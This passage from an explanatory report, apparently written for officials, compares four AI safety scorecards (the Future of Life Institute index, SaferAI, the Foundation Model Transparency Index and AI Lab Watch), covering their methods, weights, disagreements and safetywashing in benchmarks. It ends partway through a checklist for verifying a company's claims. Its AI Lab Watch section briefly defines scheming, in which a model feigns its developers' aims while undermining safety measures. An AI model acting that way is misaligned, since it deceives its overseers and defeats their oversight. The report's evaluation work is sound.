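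The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is harder to check. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web. The companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. A company could hardly break the testing promise, because it can decide that a test wasn't appropriate. The promise on alerts is more useful, and officials in the signatory countries can ask how many alerts the companies have sent and when.

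## How do the existing scorecards reach their grades?

Few officials have time to read every framework, test report and promise, so many will rely on a scorecard that reduces them to a grade. That grade depends on what the graders read, what they gave points for and how they combined the points.

Four scorecards cover the leading companies in detail. The Future of Life Institute grades the companies' safety practices as a whole. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score only the text of the companies' safety frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their models. AI Lab Watch (2025) gives one researcher's judgments of how well companies are preparing for extreme risks.

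| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Seven outside reviewers | Four SaferAI researchers | University researchers | Zach Stein-Perlman |
| Evidence | Public material and a company survey | Safety frameworks only | Companies' own reports or public material | Public material |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
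| Criteria | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 criteria in four groups | 100 indicators | Criteria in seven categories |
| Weighting | Reviewers decide within a domain; domains count equally | Fixed | One point per indicator | Fixed by the author |
| Date | Evidence to June 3, 2026 | Before Anthropic's February 2026 revision; online ratings updated July 2026 | December 2025 | July 13, 2025; unmaintained since September 2025 |
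| Highest | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 27% |
| Lowest | Mistral, 0.33 | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | DeepSeek, 1% |
| A limit its makers state | They must assume that company reports are truthful | They score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is | Scores depend on how much effort companies put in | Scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" |

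### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its index partly from the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as it stood on April 11, 2026. The institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for another edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. Mistral came last of the nine, but the index doesn't grade Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia, so this ranking can't show that Mistral is the least careful company in the industry.

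The institute's staff collected system cards, research papers, policies, interviews, test results and news reports. In April they also sent each company 35 questions about things companies rarely publish. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, didn't answer this one. Not answering can lower a company's grade, because the reviewers have less evidence about the company and because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

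Seven volunteer reviewers received the evidence on June 3. Five are AI researchers at universities, one directs an AI governance program at Oxford, and one founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

A reviewer reads the evidence on all the indicators in a domain and then gives the company a single letter grade for that domain, so the 37 indicators don't get separate grades. The risk assessment domain, for example, covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities, its elicitation methods, uplift trials, outside reviews of its tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may care most about outside testing and another about uplift trials.

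The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US university grading scale, where an A+ is 4.3, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
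| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
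| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C, but it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade there from C to B, its overall score would rise by about 0.024 (1 point ÷ 7 reviewers ÷ 6 domains), which is roughly what it needed. Google DeepMind also has a C, but its score is much further below OpenAI's than OpenAI's is below a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

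Not every reviewer graded every domain, so one person's opinion could count for even more. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. For example, they can't tell whether an average of C came from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F.

The six domains count equally, even though each has between four and ten indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. Existential safety also lowered every company's overall score. No company got above a D+ in that domain, and six failed it. Anthropic's grades in the other five domains average at least a B-.

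The index covers much more than the severe risks in companies' own frameworks. Its current-harms domain includes user privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and models' scores on standard safety tests. The institute added two indicators to that domain for the latest edition, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military uses of AI. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but still gave it the best grade for current harms. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company might oppose that ban and still test its models carefully. For an official who cares mainly about biological weapons, the risk assessment grade is therefore more useful than the overall one.

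The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of publishing documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks, though neither had published one. The institute says these ratings largely reflect regulation in China, not leadership by the companies. DeepSeek, which operates under the same regulation and also has no framework, received an F.

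The Future of Life Institute published the previous edition in December 2025, and it included 35 of the latest edition's 37 indicators. Large changes between the two are therefore meaningful, such as Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Small changes may come from the two new indicators or from the reviewer who joined the panel for the latest edition.

The institute can't verify individual company claims, and it calls its reliance on official reports "a significant limitation". When a company discloses little, the institute often can't tell whether the company is also doing little. It doesn't score spending on protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose that spending, and it may undervalue a good safety culture, which is hard to document. One reviewer described the current-harms domain as "not a fully representative assessment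 of current harm", and the institute agrees that its tests miss harms such as deaths linked to chatbots. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs in use, so a government choosing between two AI products would need other evidence.

### Scoring the text of a framework

SaferAI judges companies by what they promise in writing. Its first ratings, in 2024, used all public documents. Stelling and colleagues later used only the safety frameworks, partly because companies that publish a lot had an advantage. They also reasoned that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a system card may describe something a company did only once. Because of this change, the new scores aren't comparable with those from 2024.

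The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% for limited information, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Discretionary language scores lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, with any relevant quotations, so readers can check any of them.

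One criterion is whether a company promises to pause development if it can't meet its own safeguard requirements. Amazon scored 25% on this criterion. Amazon repeatedly commits in its framework not to deploy a model that has crossed a threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place. But it never promises to stop developing such a model, and some clauses mention only public deployment, which might leave Amazon free to use the model in-house.

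Anthropic scored 50% under version 2.2 of its policy. It had promised to pause the training of sufficiently capable models until its security met a required standard. It lost marks because its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that the policy didn't define in advance. To score higher, it would have needed to state exactly when risk becomes unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Google DeepMind scored 10% and Cohere 0%, and no company scored above 50%.

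To see how much this criterion matters, an official can multiply the weights. It makes up 20% of a subgroup, which makes up 65% of the risk analysis group, which makes up 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25%

Anthropic's 50% therefore added about 1.6 percentage points to its overall score, and Amazon's 25% added about 0.8. A company could delete its promise to stop development and barely move in the ranking, even though a minister might consider that promise the most important clause in the document.

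A criterion with even less weight accounts for Anthropic finishing first, with 34%, ahead of OpenAI, with 33%. The criterion grades how often a company repeats its tests. Anthropic scored 100% because it set both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests, while OpenAI scored 0%. The criterion has a weight of 1.25%, so that difference is worth about as much as the whole gap between the two companies.

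G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

These percentages are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. They took it from older industries, which have had decades to develop their practices. To find out what is already achievable, they took the highest score that any company had received on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. For example, G42 scored highest for its management risk committee and Amazon for the precision of its security measures. A hypothetical company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

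The 54% figure makes it harder for a company to argue that better commitments are impractical, because a competitor has already written each one down. But reaching 54% would not show that a company's commitments are adequate. The best clauses combined would score only 39% in risk analysis, compared with 75% in governance.

A high score also wouldn't prove that a framework works. A company could earn credit for a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires an unqualified auditor. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people might disagree about whether a clause deserves 25% or 50%.

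Companies can lose points by revising a framework. OpenAI removed the safety drills and the strong emphasis on finding unknown kinds of catastrophic risk that were in its first version. Google DeepMind replaced a fixed testing schedule with a promise of "regular" tests. Stelling and colleagues list these changes among those that lowered each company's score.

Anthropic released version 3 of its policy after the assessment closed, so its 50% for pausing is for a promise it has since rewritten. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Anyone quoting a SaferAI score should take it from SaferAI's ratings site and give the date, because the 34% in the paper may be out of date.

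### One point for each disclosure

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people can build many different products. In the latest edition, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough information. The study of the White House commitments used similar yes-or-no scores.

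Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired its training data, and nine cover computing power, including energy use. The index's other indicators concern the model itself and what happens after release. A company that reports high energy use earns the same point as one that reports low energy use. IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, is therefore evidence that IBM is unusually open, but not that its models are safe.

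Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. They had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to help with the search but checked everything the agents found.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, had the three highest scores, averaging 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies often published results from safety and capability tests but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable.

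The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, which Wan and colleagues give as 40 in their abstract. The two editions scored different companies on different indicators, so the drop alone does not show that AI companies became much more secretive in a year.

Roughly half of the fall comes from four companies added in the 2025 edition: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers lowered the average by about 8.5 points. Five companies from 2024 also dropped out, which may have raised or lowered the average.

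Changed criteria probably explain some of the rest. The researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024 but revised them for 2025. Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that they added new topics and set stricter standards for several old ones to make sure that disclosures were useful. As a result, a company could lose points even if it published exactly what it had in 2024.

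Companies also cooperated less in 2025. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. In 2024, when the researchers first asked for such reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures accounted for much of that year's rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

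Some companies did become more secretive, regardless of how the indicators changed. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

The averages alone can't show how much of the change came from harder criteria, weaker cooperation or greater secrecy. To separate these causes, someone would need to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators. The changes in individual companies' scores are more useful, because all the companies faced the same new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer gained. Harder indicators might affect some companies more than others, but they are unlikely to be the only reason Meta lost so much more than Amazon. An official could ask Meta which disclosures it stopped making and why.

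### AI Lab Watch and a 2023 assessment

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch on his own. He listed actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks, grouped them into seven categories and scored each company from public information. He weighted each category by how important he thought it was and how informative the evidence about it could be. The table shows the three highest-scoring companies as of July 13, 2025. "Scheming" means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures.

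| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
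| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Anthropic earned about 12 of its 27 points from risk assessment and more than 9 from safety research, so two of the seven categories produced nearly four-fifths of its score. The weights had little effect on the ranking. If all seven categories had counted equally, Anthropic would have scored about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, so someone who disputes the ranking would do better to check Stein-Perlman's scores within the categories.

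He had doubts about those scores, writing on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". When he announced a redesigned version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he called it mostly a collection of information, but defended the numbers as much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Visitors could click on a score to see the details behind it. These details are more useful to an official than the percentage because they describe something a company did or failed to do.

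Stein-Perlman was still adjusting scores shortly before he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. For example, he raised Meta and xAI from 1% to 6% for risk assessment. The results are now more than a year old and don't cover any model released in 2026. The Future of Life Institute still uses his record of companies' safety research and adds newer publications to it.

In 2023, companies published safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave each policy a percentage score. Amazon's received 58%. The assessors praised its section on the physical security of data centers but took off points because it didn't mention risk management or commit Amazon to outside audits. They called their work a rapid review and invited criticism. The 58% isn't comparable with the 18% that Amazon later received from SaferAI, which applied different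 criteria to a different document.

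## Why do the scorecards disagree, and what do they miss?

A minister could read on one scorecard that Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, and on two others that it is far behind. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21%. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Google DeepMind higher. These are the five companies that all three graded:

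| Company | SaferAI (frameworks from before February 2026) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | Future of Life Institute (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 0.65 (F) |

Stelling and colleagues noticed the reversal and explained that they scored only what a framework promises, while the other two scorecards also count things like safety research and model cards. Meta's framework made clearer commitments to work out how a model could cause a catastrophe, and more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary language, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They concluded that the scorecards measure different things and "complement rather than contradict each other".

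The other scorecards support this explanation. The institute grades frameworks separately, and Meta's C- was only one step below Google DeepMind's C. For information sharing, the gap was four steps. On AI Lab Watch, about 70% of Google DeepMind's lead came from the risk assessment and safety research categories, which cover work that SaferAI deliberately left out.

The different dates don't explain the reversal. AI Lab Watch's 5% score for Meta is dated July 13, 2025, and four days later MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported Meta's SaferAI score as 22%.

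Meta's lead on SaferAI's scorecard was also tiny. Google DeepMind scored 10% on the criterion about pausing development. If it had scored 50%, as Anthropic did, its total would have risen by 1.3 percentage points, probably enough to pass Meta.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that two agencies' ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

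Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What differs | Their example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How agencies judge the same thing | One judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | What agencies include | One counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | How important agencies consider each part | One gives labor practices more weight than lobbying | 6% |

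To get these figures, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a rating. They then calculated how much of the difference between two ratings came from each source. The results were similar for 2017 and with a different set of categories.

Credit ratings agree so closely partly because they predict a definite outcome, whether a borrower will default. In a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. AI scorecards don't have one either, so nobody can check which scorecard was right by counting catastrophes a few years later.

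Five companies are too few to repeat the calculation for AI, but the same three categories help sort the disagreements. Meta and Google DeepMind switch order between scorecards mainly because the scorecards differ in scope.

AI Lab Watch and the institute ranked xAI and Google DeepMind in opposite orders on information sharing, probably partly because they measured different things. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks. A year later, the institute gave xAI a D and Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing. AI Lab Watch looked at what companies shared about incidents, risks and their models' capabilities. The institute also looked at whether companies had signed voluntary agreements and published their system prompts, the standing instructions they give a chatbot. The companies may also have changed during the year. An official who hears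 that a company is "good at transparency" should find out what the grader counted.

Even graders who use the same criteria can disagree. In the study of the 2023 White House commitments, two researchers gave the same yes-or-no score only 76% of the time before the team settled their differences.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", often called a halo effect. An agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others, beyond what the company and the category could explain. This effect accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. It could affect AI scorecards too. Anthropic led five of the institute's six domains, which may be because it is better in all five or because reviewers who admired it in one domain were generous in others. The institute could help outsiders check by publishing the individual grades without the reviewers' names.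 AI Lab Watch is more exposed to this problem because one person made all its judgments.

### What happens when the weights change

The institute counts all six domains equally, but an official who cares only about severe risks might want to ignore the domain on current harms. Anyone can estimate the effect of leaving it out by converting the July 2026 letter grades into numbers and averaging those for the other five domains.

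| Company | Published score | Average of all six letter grades | Average without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

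Removing the current harms domain from the ranking leaves the top four in the same order but moves xAI from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. xAI had an F in that domain, partly because of reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each had a C-.

This estimate is rough because letter grades leave out the decimals in the underlying scores. Z.ai's six letter grades average 0.57, well below its published score of 0.88. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai in that column even with all six domains included, although the institute ranked it just behind.

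A more careful calculation starts from Z.ai's published score of 0.88, which is the average of six domain scores that add up to about 5.28. If the institute uses the same grade boundaries for domains as for overall grades, a C- could be anything from 1.7 to just under 2.0. Subtracting that and dividing by five gives Z.ai an average between 0.66 and 0.72 in the other domains. The same method gives Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70 and xAI between 0.64 and 0.78, so any of the three could be fifth.

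Hidden decimals can't change the order of the top four, because Anthropic would have at least 2.59, OpenAI about 2.3, Google DeepMind about 2.0 and Meta about 1.4. An official can reasonably repeat that the institute's reviewers graded Anthropic well above Meta. But Z.ai's published lead over Alibaba Cloud was 0.01, and two reviewers could have erased it by each raising Alibaba Cloud one step in one domain.

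### Where the scorecards agree

Of the five companies that all three scorecards cover, Anthropic always comes first, xAI always comes last, and OpenAI always beats Meta. The graders also agree that nobody is doing well. The highest scores were 34%, 27% and a C+.

Agreement between scorecards is better evidence when the graders work independently, and these graders were not fully independent. For its frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had gathered. For its existential safety domain, it used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and added newer work. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but they might have missed an important clause in a framework if SaferAI had overlooked it.

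Anthropic would still rank first without this shared material. With those two domains removed, its letter grades average 2.83, compared with 2.25 for OpenAI and 2.18 for Google DeepMind. Even the most favorable exact scores consistent with those letter grades wouldn't put OpenAI ahead.

All three scorecards also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that misdescribed its tests could mislead every grader at once. The people behind all three worry about extreme risks, which influences what they look for. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, made by university researchers, has a different purpose. In 2025 xAI shared last place on it with Midjourney, which lends some separate support to xAI's low standing, at least on openness. The index gives less support to Anthropic's standing, because Anthropic finished in the middle.

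### Better paperwork

A company can raise its score by publishing more about its work without changing the work. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but argue that a company should be willing to write down the practices they look for, because outsiders can't hold it to a promise it hasn't made public.

Answering the institute's survey might be enough to raise a company's overall grade. It is one of ten indicators for information sharing. Suppose a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally and graded an answer as an A and no answer as an F. Answering would then add 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to the overall score. xAI didn't answer in 2026 and missed a D- by 0.05, so under these assumptions, answering would have lifted it out of the failing grades. Its answers might also have revealed good or bad practices that would have changed its grades in other domains.

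According to the institute, the companies without a safety framework also got some credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

A company can also write its framework to suit the grader. SaferAI publishes its criteria and weights, with suggestions for improving each of its 780 scores. Companies can use these suggestions to become more careful, or only to raise their scores. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI oversight and argue that better tests can reduce the problem but can't eliminate it, so overseers need ways to notice when a measure has stopped working and to replace it. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on an ESG rating might similarly raise the rating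 without achieving what it is meant to encourage.

The law gives companies some reason not to promise things just to please a grader. Under California's SB 53, a large developer could be fined for an insincere promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability, and regard this as part of the accountability frameworks should provide. The threat is weaker if the company can easily delete the promise later. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Someone who read only the final version would not have known about the earlier thresholds.

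### Safety tests that measure ability

Four of the nine indicators in the institute's current-harms domain are sets of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers give to many models. A model can score higher on some of these tests just by being more capable.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this was. It combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score, then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. In the table, a correlation near 1 means more capable models look safer on the test, and a negative correlation means they look less safe.

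| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get around a model's rules | -0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's opinion back to them | -0.67 |
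| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, is about 0.82. On this evidence, ETHICS and TruthfulQA track general ability about as closely as one mathematics exam tracks another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

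A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer factual mistakes may be less likely to give harmful advice by accident. But a company shouldn't get special credit for safety when any stronger model would have brought the same improvement. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they suggest that a company has to work to stop some dangers from growing as its models improve. *Safetywashing* recommends that designers of safety benchmarks report how closely their scores correlate with capability, which would let an official ask a company whether its new model became safer or just more capable.

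Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, but later work found related problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently. The scoring method sometimes seemed to matter more than the subject. For example, two tests that used an AI model to judge answers tended to agree more than two tests of the same concept.

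One of their examples concerns BBQ, a test of social bias. A question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias test for which companies report results on recent commercial models. They also caution that safety tests may disagree because safety has many parts, not because the tests are badly built.

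Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would therefore be right 52.7% of the time and catch every unsafe record:

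F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models in the comparison, although the program can't tell safe behavior from unsafe.

Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on science questions, had the best safety score of 18 models. The score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so incompetence may have helped Llama look safe. On a separate test, R-Judge, it was the worst of the 18 at recognizing harmless behavior.

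The same researchers nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Across seven models, higher scores on AgentHarm went with lower scores for recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge (a correlation of -0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was almost zero. AI scorecards cover between seven and 13 companies, so a pattern such as "European companies are less safe" could be based on a single company. In the institute's index, for example, Mistral is the only European company.

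None of these papers shows how closely scores across the institute's whole current-harms domain correlate with capability. If reviewers weighted the domain's indicators equally, the four sets of benchmarks would make up only about 7% of a company's overall score. The reviewers were also cautious about good results, and one described passing such tests as "basic functionality".

### What a grade leaves out

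The institute grades every company against the same absolute standards, but some companies' models are more dangerous than others. Mistral's F and Anthropic's C+, for example, don't show which company's models could do more damage. The WMDP results suggest that dangerous knowledge tends to increase with ability, so the leading developers need better safeguards than the others just to pose the same risk.

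Safety also depends on who uses a model and for what. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm. A benchmark that tests the model alone can't show whether a company notices a dangerous customer.

Graders can also miss dangers that nobody has listed. One of the institute's reviewers complained that companies used an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and didn't discuss how they chose which risks to test. SaferAI grades companies on whether they look for unknown kinds of risk, and every company scored between 0 and 10%. Officials can use that score to identify companies that fail to search, but they still won't know what those companies would have found.

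### The graders' interests

The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had allowed competition to override safety. Companies score higher on the index for taking some positions that the institute favors. One indicator covers their engagement with AI safety regulation, and another covers whether they endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in their domain evenly, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score.

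The institute replies that it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. That rules out some financial motives, but not shared opinions. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Strong views don't make a reviewer's grades wrong, and experts usually have opinions about their subject. But a reader who is less worried about existential risk might reasonably give less weight to that domain.

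SaferAI has a more direct conflict over G42, whose framework it helped write and then ranked ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI publishes its reasons for each of G42's scores, and removing G42 wouldn't change the order of the other 11 companies. But SaferAI's help may have improved G42's safety practices, or only brought G42's document closer to what SaferAI was looking for, and SaferAI's method can't distinguish between the two.

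Researchers who criticize benchmarks have interests too. Several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which supplies one of the four sets of benchmarks in the institute's index. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, also advises xAI. Some of Desai's co-authors work for Microsoft, which these benchmarks can make look good or bad. Both groups described their methods in detail, so other specialists can check the results without having to trust the researchers.

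### Do grades change what companies do?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The evidence from AI scorecards is mixed.

The transparency index had the clearest effect, as its 2024 edition prompted companies to release new information. But far fewer cooperated a year later. Low grades may lead some companies to improve and others to stop answering questions.

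Other improvements have several possible causes. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after the Future of Life Institute criticized companies in July 2025 for keeping theirs private, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative was also campaigning for companies to publish them. OpenAI had published its policy before the institute's first index came out. MLex reported that Meta's SaferAI score rose from 14% to 22% in a year. Meta had published its first framework during that time, and SaferAI had changed which documents it counted.

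Bad publicity didn't stop the leading companies from weakening their promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best framework grade of the nine companies, and its overall grade stayed at C+. The reviewers may have had good reasons, since the new framework was more detailed than its competitors'. But a company that expected to lose first place for dropping an important promise would have learned that it could drop the promise and stay first.

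Disagreement between scorecards may also weaken their influence. Berg and colleagues argue that conflicting ESG ratings give companies mixed signals about what to improve, and so less reason to invest in it. Meta could raise its SaferAI score by rewriting a few clauses, while the institute's reviewers would also want more testing and better treatment of dissenting employees. If Meta only wanted a good score to show a minister, rewriting the clauses would be much easier.

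## How can an official check a claim before a meeting?

An official who has to brief a minister on a company's safety claim can check it in about six hours, using public documents and email. The steps are the same for every company. Each finding needs a date, because many will be outdated within months.

1. Restate the claim so that it could be false (30 minutes). Add what the company is measuring, whom it is comparing itself with, and when. If no fact could contradict the result, ask the company for a clearer claim.
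2. Find the dated document behind it (45 minutes). This will usually be a system card or a safety framework. Note the version and the model it describes.
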